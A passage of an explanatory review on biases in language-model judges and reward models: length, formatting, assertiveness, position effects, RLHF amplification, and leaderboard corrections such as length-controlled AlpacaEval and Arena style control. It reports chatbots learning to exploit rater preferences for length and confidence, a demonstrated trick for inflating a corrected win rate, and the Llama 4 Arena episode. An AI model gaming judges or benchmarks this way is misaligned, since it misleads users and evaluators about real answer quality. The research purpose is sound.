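When only one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge sometimes reached nearly 100% when the correct solution came from the much stronger model, but judges were often right less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker one. The difference in ability between the two models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in accuracy.

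The judges were not told which model had written which solution. Stephan and colleagues suspect that the judges detected a more convincing writing style. To test for such cues, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from the words in the solutions or from patterns in their parts of speech. The classifiers were right 70% to 75% of the time.

This is suggestive, but shared mistakes could produce the same result. A problem that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right is likely to contain a trap. The judge is often a strong model too, so it may fall into the same trap and prefer the solution that matches its own. Its wrong choice would then come from a mistake in the mathematics rather than a preference for better writing.

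The classifiers don't rule this out. The words in a solution reveal the subject of the problem and perhaps its difficulty, and both could help predict the verdict. Parts of speech reveal less about the subject, but they may identify which model wrote the solution. Since stronger models are right more often, a classifier that could identify them could predict many of a judge's verdicts even if style had no effect on them. A better test would rewrite the strong model's wrong solutions in the weak model's style, and vice versa, without changing the mathematics.

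Favouring the stronger model can even raise a judge's accuracy. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems and another 60%, independently. The stronger model alone solves 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of problems, and the weaker one alone solves 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. A judge that always sided with the stronger model would be right on 36 of every 42 problems that exactly one model solves. That is enough to rank the two models, and the large judges did consistently identify the better one, but such a judge would be wrong on every problem that only the weaker model solved.

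### When the judge cannot check the answer

In some uses, the judge lacks the information needed to check an answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created this situation deliberately in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations from the story, and a program had checked the quotations against the text.

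The researchers report that the judges favoured longer arguments, even when these were of lower quality. In a tournament on 291 questions, they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and the ratings rose with the word limit. The tournament alone doesn't prove that padding raised the ratings, because a longer argument has room for more evidence. But because ratings rose with length, the researchers could not tell whether a new debating method produced better arguments or just longer ones, so they rejected any argument outside a range of 70 to 150 words. They also ran every judgment in both orders. In a quarter of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

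With these controls, debate raised the language model judge's accuracy from 48% without any arguments to 76%, compared with 92.5% when the judge could read the story. The judge was more accurate when it saw only the checked quotations than when it read the full debate. Persuasive prose apparently helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the one with the right answer.

Choosing the most persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate when a single model argued for one answer, but more accurate when two debaters argued for opposing answers. This matters for supervising AI systems that know more than their judge, because the judge has little besides the arguments to go on.

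Length can hide errors from experts too, at least at first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more than 3,500 words containing contradictions and invented legal provisions, and the human examiners commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model graded the exam and differed substantially from the examiners, though the study can't show whether this was because of the polished writing or the judge's poor knowledge of Polish law.

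Style doesn't always outweigh facts when a model chooses an answer. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied systems that look up passages and answer from them. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B a true passage written by a human and a false one that the model had written itself. The models took their answer from the true passage 67% to 81% of the time.

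Prior knowledge explains only some of this success. In a wider mix of true and false passages, the models chose the true one 57% to 75% of the time on questions they had failed in all five attempts without help. The researchers had made passages false by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one, which may have left clues in the surrounding text.

The scores also depended on the task. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated the quality of single passages, both scored their own false passages slightly higher than the true human ones. When they rated how well a passage answered the question, GPT-3.5 scored the true passages higher, but Llama 2 still scored its own false ones higher on one of the two datasets. GPT-3.5's scores depended more on facts when the question was narrower, as GPT-4's did in 2023 when it rated accuracy separately.

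This is limited evidence against style bias because the false passages were mostly paraphrases and were not specially polished. In a smaller test with only true passages, GPT-3.5 chose passages tailored to the question over ordinary ones 75% to 86% of the time, while Llama 2 did so 38% to 57% of the time.

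## Comparisons with human raters and the effect of training on their preferences

People also respond to length, formatting and tone. In the 2024 test by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, fake references swayed the human participants as well as the models. Developers train chatbots partly on human choices and then use similar models as judges, so some of a judge's biases may come from people.

### A measure based on human choices

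Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, first had GPT-4 compare answers that a small model had written to three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. When the difference in length was large enough, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer. That did not prove a bias, because the longer posts may have been better. The researchers therefore turned to pairs of conversations that people had already compared, and defined verbosity bias as

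(judge's error rate when people chose the shorter answer) − (judge's error rate when people chose the longer answer)

An error here is any disagreement with the human choice. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so both disagreed with people much more often when people had chosen the shorter answer.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs and choose the longer answer on 60 of them. Two imaginary judges then compare the same pairs:

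| Judge | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Score | Times it chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 60 (10%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 0.30 | 70 |
| B | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.10 | 60 |

Judge B chooses the longer answer exactly as often as people do but still gets a positive score, because its 12 errors in each direction are a larger share of the 40 pairs on which people chose the shorter answer than of the 60 on which they chose the longer one. If B's verdicts were otherwise unrelated to the human choices, its score would be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. For this effect alone to produce GPT-4's 0.328, people would have had to choose the longer answer on at least 66% of the pairs. That would be a strong preference for longer answers, so GPT-4 probably did favour length more than people did.

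Another limitation, which Saito and colleagues acknowledge, is that the measure records which answer is longer but not by how much. A judge that favours slightly longer answers and penalises much longer ones could score zero because the two biases cancel out. The researchers recommend plotting the judge's agreement with people against the difference in length between the answers.

### People and models judging similar answers

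In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. Three people and GPT-4 compared each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. This preference weakened when the difference was more than 100 words, and the researchers suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish.

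This result does not necessarily contradict Saito and colleagues', because their measure can be positive even when a judge and people favour longer answers equally, as with judge B. The two studies also used different languages and answers. Watts and colleagues did not hold quality fixed, so the shared tendency to favour longer answers could be a bias or a reasonable preference for fuller ones.

People and GPT-4 differed more clearly in how often they declared a tie. When people had marked both answers as containing made-up information, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, and people did so 53% of the time.

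*From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang and colleagues, compares human and model preferences in existing datasets. The answers chatbot users voted for had on average 20% more words than the ones they rejected. The difference was 36% in AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, but only 13% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated answers on four criteria, including truthfulness. The researchers conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold text and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. But the datasets contain different answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference between the judges. The preference for formatting may also be less widely shared than these averages suggest, since Soumik's two human annotators had no clear preference for markdown.

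Human raters are not perfectly consistent either. The 2025 paper *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced a set of consistency tests called SAGE and gave part of it to 20 graduate-level students. The easy pairs of answers came from models of very different ability, while the hard pairs came from a single model. Human verdicts conflicted between the two answer orders on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. On the full set of questions, the rates were 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16.4% and 50.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

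Unlike ordinary flip rates, the human figures combine the effect of order with disagreement between people, because the researchers gave the two orders to different people so that nobody would remember an earlier verdict. A fairer comparison would give the two orders to two different models, which would also disagree about some answers. In *PARIKSHA*, where three people judged each pair, human verdicts stayed the same on more than 90% of pairs after a swap. This suggests that much of the inconsistency among the students came from disagreement rather than position bias, though the tasks were different.

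### Confident answers and missed errors

A shared preference is more worrying when it hides mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They added a hidden instruction to make the answers more or less assertive, or more or less complex. To vary assertiveness, they told the model either to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or to be authoritative and persuasive.

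One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, with instructions to look up facts online. Another group rated overall quality. The researchers then checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers with at least one factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
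| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to contain errors, but that doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them. Complexity had no similar effect on factual judgments. Crowdworkers reported about the same error rate in simple and complex answers, while the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

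The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not fully independent. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

Factual errors also had little influence on overall quality ratings. In an earlier experiment from the same paper, refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. Across the answers with varied tone, assertiveness correlated with quality ratings (0.68). This could mean that people reward assertiveness or that better answers sound more assertive.

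Hosking and colleagues infer that training on human ratings could increase a model's assertiveness faster than its quality. Their direct evidence is a comparison between Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and Cohere's Command 52B. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command at the same quality rating. The two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

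### How human preferences reach a judge

The usual route from human raters to a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour.
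4. Developers use the resulting chatbot, or a similar one, as a judge. Its verdicts can replace the human choices in the first step when they train the next model.

A slight human preference can become much stronger along the way. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices exactly gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for what the chatbot does after ideal training:

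new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot's behavior. If the chatbot originally wrote the long answer half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 58. The chatbot then writes the long answer 98% of the time, although people preferred it only 60% of the time.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes training on human feedback (RLHF) from training on another model's feedback and from training on rewards that a program can verify, such as those for a correct final answer in maths. Verified rewards do not pass on a rater's preference for bold text, but most questions about writing or advice have no answer that a program can check.

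### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this route with a small Llama model and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers. RLCD uses artificial pairs, made by prompting a model to write one good answer and one bad one.

To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, one study grouped answers by length in ranges of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If training had only made answers longer, rewards within a group would not have risen.

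| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
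| Win rate over the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the original model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for all but an estimated 2% of the reward gain, even though people had preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. The estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers used a stronger penalty to keep answers shorter, length still accounted for all but 15% of the gain.

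The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. The resulting chatbots did about as well against the original model as those trained with the reward model. Language models imitating human raters judged these comparisons, and these judges may have favoured longer answers. But length alone can't explain the trained chatbots' wins. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than length-only training did, yet those answers won about half the time. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

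Balancing the data did not always remove the preference for longer answers. After the researchers matched the number of longer and shorter preferred answers in RLCD, the correlation between length and reward was still 0.62. They found that reward models learned little from most pairs and were most confident on pairs where the longer answer was preferred. A simple feature that works on easy examples may therefore dominate the scores even when it predicts preferences poorly overall.

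### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a formatting preference in a reward model. They removed every answer containing a list from a preference dataset, trained the model on the rest and tested it on pairs that differed only in whether they used a list. It preferred the list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs), the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% (about 500 pairs), it was 77.5%. In the same test for bold text, adding 0.7% biased data raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

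These results probably overstate how easily the same number of pairs would bias a reward model trained on an ordinary dataset. The researchers had removed all other examples of the feature, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. Still, the results show that a preference does not have to be common in the data to have a large effect on the reward model.

Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text, particularly when the reward model kept scoring their new answers throughout training. Removing formatted answers from the preference data was not enough to stop this, since one chatbot that already used a lot of formatting used even more after training with the reward model from the cleaned data.

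### Length and confidence in newer reward models

By 2026, developers had partly stopped models from learning human raters' preference for length, and had sometimes overcorrected. The newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* did worse when the correct maths solution was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and the paper suggests that this curation may have created the opposite bias. The newer judges in the CALM rerun also penalised padding, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

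Reward models still prefer confident answers. The same study added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five reward models, old and new, preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This fits Hosking and colleagues' warning about human ratings, though the study did not trace the preference to particular raters.

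Correcting for length can make this problem worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

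When a reward model favours several features, reducing the reward for one can push the chatbot towards another, which the researchers call bias substitution. A test on a fixed set of answers can miss this because the trained chatbot writes different answers from those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers a model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. Many more features could be involved, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks as well as length and bold text.

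### Whether human taste is the right standard

Saito and colleagues argue that a judge replacing human raters only needs to reach the same conclusions they would, whether or not a longer answer is more helpful. By this standard, when GPT-4 changed its verdict after an answer gained bold text, it made an error only if people would not have changed their minds too.

Hosking and colleagues take the opposite view, that human ratings are an imperfect stand-in for how useful an answer is. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also objects to treating human labels as a gold standard. If people and a judge have the same bias, measuring their agreement won't reveal it. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a cautious correct answer and an assertive wrong one, and people choose the wrong one 70 times. A judge that copies every human choice would always agree with people but be correct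 only 30% of the time. Saito and colleagues' measure would give it a score of zero, meaning no verbosity bias, however long the answers were. A judge that always chooses the correct answer would agree with people only 30% of the time.

The disagreement depends partly on whether people would stand by their choices if they knew more. Someone who likes bulleted lists will probably still like them after learning that the plain version contains the same information, so a judge predicting that person's preferences should take this taste into account. But a crowdworker who chose an assertive answer without noticing a factual error would probably change the verdict after seeing it, and a judge that copies the original choice reproduces a mistake. The case for matching human preferences is therefore stronger for formatting than for confidence. Length falls somewhere in between, because extra text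 can be useful, merely pleasant or a way to hide errors.

Matching human taste is a suitable goal for a judge used to predict which version of a chatbot people will enjoy, or which of two accurate summaries they will find easier to read. The raters should then resemble the intended users, since a small group of paid annotators may have different tastes. Checking medical advice, legal analysis or code requires an independent standard, such as verified facts, tests or careful expert review. Public leaderboards based on human votes can show which model voters prefer, but not, on their own, which model is more accurate.

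Training is the hardest case. Saito and colleagues made their argument about judges that label training data, where the purpose is to copy human choices cheaply. But training can turn a 60% preference into a feature of nearly every answer, so a bias that does little harm in a single comparison can do much more when the judge's choices are used as a reward. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that even a genuine human preference about formatting can cause problems when a chatbot learns to exploit it. A judge used in training therefore needs to be checked against an independent standard, even if it agrees perfectly with the raters.

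## Regressions on leaderboard data that remove length and style

Leaderboard organisers cannot easily use the experiments described so far. They rank models by the answers those models write, so padding or trimming an answer would change what they want to rank. Length and quality also vary together in these answers, because a longer answer may contain more padding or more information. Organisers usually leave the answers unchanged and adjust the ratings afterwards, using a regression to estimate how much length and formatting contributed to the verdicts.

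### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

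P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

Here logistic(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the difference in overall strength, and the question term allows for some questions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) / s)

where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so the first 150 extra words can count for more than the next 300. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, predict the verdict on every question again and average the results.

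Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, and that φ is 0.8 and s is 150 words. On three questions, the formula gives:

| Question | Extra words | Length term | Question term | Predicted win rate | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.61 | 0.3 | 62% | 48% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 450 | 0.80 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Average | | | | 52% | 40% |

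Before the correction, the weaker model seems to beat the baseline.

The researchers estimate φ separately for each model by checking whether it does better on questions where its answers are relatively long. If a model's answers were longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every question, much of the correction would probably not be applied, because the regression could not separate the model's length term from its model term.

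To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary.

| Model | Win rate: verbose | Win rate: normal | Win rate: concise | Length-controlled: verbose | Length-controlled: normal | Length-controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
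| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8% | 9.2% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15 points to 12, but its scores also rose, so the range shrank more in relative terms. Some variation in scores may be legitimate, since asking for detail can produce a better answer.

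The correction also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a suggestive but not conclusive increase (p = 0.07). The Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so a closer match to their ranking does not show that the corrected score measures quality independently of length.

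Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 56% of the baseline's length, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

A developer could also exploit the correction by keeping only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting all the others to a few characters. Short answers then nearly always lose, so the regression predicts a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced the latter to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

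These results are from 2024, and the leaderboard no longer appears to be maintained. In August 2026, OpenTrain's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a page that tracks research code, reported that nobody had updated the benchmark's repository for 358 days.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's verdicts are human votes, so a style correction there measures what voters like and not the bias of a language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method that the site's founders introduced. They added four style terms to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the ratings:

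P(A beats B) = logistic(θA − θB + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold)

For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference gives a length term of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

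Length mattered far more than formatting. If the rescaled features have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The same difference in bold text would win only 50.5%.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length. The small coefficients are compatible with the experiments in which GPT-4 strongly preferred bold text, because those experiments compared otherwise identical answers, while the Arena's answers also differ in content and are judged by people.

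The table shows how the ranks changed after the correction. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest, which suggests that style had contributed to their high ranks. LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change.

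LMSYS later applied the same regression to Arena-Hard-Auto, where a language model takes the voters' place. There the style coefficients describe the judge.

The leaderboard, now run by the company Arena, still uses style control. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a tracking site, labels the style-controlled version of the text ranking from late October 2026 as the default view. In August 2025, however, Arena made the uncorrected version of the search ranking the default because style affected votes on search answers differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

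In May 2026, the company added two more terms for votes collected by a new method that turns some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier replies in the chat.

### When length carries information

Controlling for length removes real quality if longer answers are better because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* by splitting an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information, which usually grows with length.

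When Hu and colleagues pasted a GPT-4 answer three times in a row, the GPT-4 judge preferred the original more often than the tripled version. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects this judge mainly through the information it adds.

AdapAlpaca, a different correction, changes the reference answer instead of adjusting the win rate. GPT-4 wrote reference answers to AlpacaEval's questions in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each answer with a reference in the same range. A 150-word answer is therefore compared with a reference of at most 200 words, rather than the usual reference, which averages 364 words.

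The researchers had 25 people who work with language models judge the same comparisons. They tested three models with instructions to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. In the table, they call the last of these the "improved prompt".

| Model and instruction | GPT-4 judge, usual reference | Length-controlled | People, usual reference | People, matched length | GPT-4 judge, matched length |
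|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4, improved prompt | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8% | 38.6% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, improved prompt | 56.5% | 42.6% | 53.5% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
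| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 13.2% | 31.0% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 42.7% | 38.5% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, improved prompt | 48.9% | 40.6% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 44.0% |

The length-controlled win rate is supposed to predict how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as the reference answers. Hu and colleagues criticise it for differing by as much as 24 points from people's choices against the usual reference, but those people compared answers of unequal length. Their verdicts on answers of matched length are a fairer standard.

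By that standard, the correction makes the win rate more accurate for long answers but less accurate for short ones. For the detailed and improved-prompt answers, the length-controlled win rate differs from the human one by 4.6 points on average, compared with 7.2 for the ordinary win rate. For the concise answers, the average differences are 15.5 and 7.4 points. This comparison is imperfect because the regression estimates the win rate as if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's, while AdapAlpaca uses reference answers as short as the model's.

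GPT-4's result with the improved prompt is good evidence for the objection. People preferred its answers over references of similar length 59% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate was 49%, which implies no improvement. The correction seems to have removed a gain in quality along with the gain from length.

AdapAlpaca's win rates differ from the human ones by one point on average. All nine gaps are between 0.7 and 1.2 points, which is surprisingly close, since random disagreements on 805 questions would normally make some of them larger. Overall win rates can also match even if people and the judge disagree about many individual answers.

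GPT-4's answers in the five length ranges provide another test of the regression, since the same model wrote all of them. Against the usual reference, the ordinary win rate rose from 20.7% for the shortest answers to 71.2% for those of about 700 words, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 43.8% to 54.3%. For answers of about 900 words, the ordinary rate was still 67.0%, but the length-controlled rate fell to 36.2%. A likely reason is that almost none of those answers were as short as the reference, so the regression had to extrapolate to predict the win rate at equal length.

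Matching lengths also helps show how much of a training gain comes from longer answers. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made answers 39% to 45% longer and raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Against references of matched length, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, roughly 70% to 85% as large.

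Length-matched references can hide pointless length. In one example, a model used more than 500 words to answer whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred this answer to the much shorter usual reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was also more than 500 words long, GPT-4 and people agreed. But both long answers would badly serve someone who wanted a quick verdict, and the matched comparison does not penalise either for its length.

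### Style that accompanies ability

A regression can also attribute differences in ability to length. Suppose a judge ignores length. A model writes 300 words on subjects it knows well and wins 70% of those comparisons. On other subjects, it writes 100 words and wins 30%. The baseline always writes 100 words. If the two kinds of subject are equally common, the model's win rate is 50%, with no length bias to correct. But its longer answers win more often, so the regression would attribute the difference to length and predict a win rate of 30% at equal length.

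AlpacaEval's question term reduces this error only if the same questions are also hard for other models. Estimating a strength for every model partly protects against a simpler mistake, which is crediting length for the wins of better models that also tend to write longer answers. The length effect is then estimated from differences between answers by the same model, but the regression still can't show why a model's longer answers won.

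LMSYS accepts this objection and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. It calls the analysis observational and proposes randomised trials of length and formatting. Dubois and colleagues prompted models to be brief or detailed for whole sets of answers, and an experimenter could instead assign such prompts at random to individual questions. This would break the link between length and what the model knows, but it would not separate length from content, because a brief answer usually also says less.

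### Llama 4 and features outside the regression

A regression corrects only for the features it contains, so developers can gain votes through other features. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version, which was not the version people could download. In April 2025, the Arena's operators, by then called LMArena, publicly criticised Meta, saying it should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

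LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving Meta's Llama 4 entry. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the entry's answers were longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta replied that it was experimenting with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. LMArena then tightened its policies and added the downloadable version, which placed 32nd according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

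The customisation may have changed the content of the answers as well as their style, so the difference between the two versions does not measure style bias. The experimental version also remained popular with voters. It was ninth in an uncorrected ranking of votes released that July, printed in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

The original style control had no terms for emojis or tone. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added both in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each chatbot's tone. The experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had the largest influence, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.004 for emojis. If those figures are right, emojis did little to help Llama 4 once the other features are accounted for.

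Adding more features to the regression does not solve the problem, because each one can remove credit for something voters had good reason to like. For example, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. Controlling for tone could penalise a model for doing what those users wanted.

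## Theory and studies of model internals on where the biases arise

Swapping two answers can change a judge's verdict only if part of the judge depends on where text appears in the prompt. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all language models, that part is attention.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. A series of layers updates these numbers, and in each layer, attention lets a token draw on other tokens. The model scores how relevant the others are, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' numbers in those proportions. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", "it" might give most of its weight to "trophy".

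Attention depends on order in two ways. A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so tokens in the second answer can draw on the first answer, but not the reverse. Position encodings add information about distance, and the common kinds tend to favour nearby tokens. ALiBi lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount for every token of distance, while RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position.

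### Why early text gains influence

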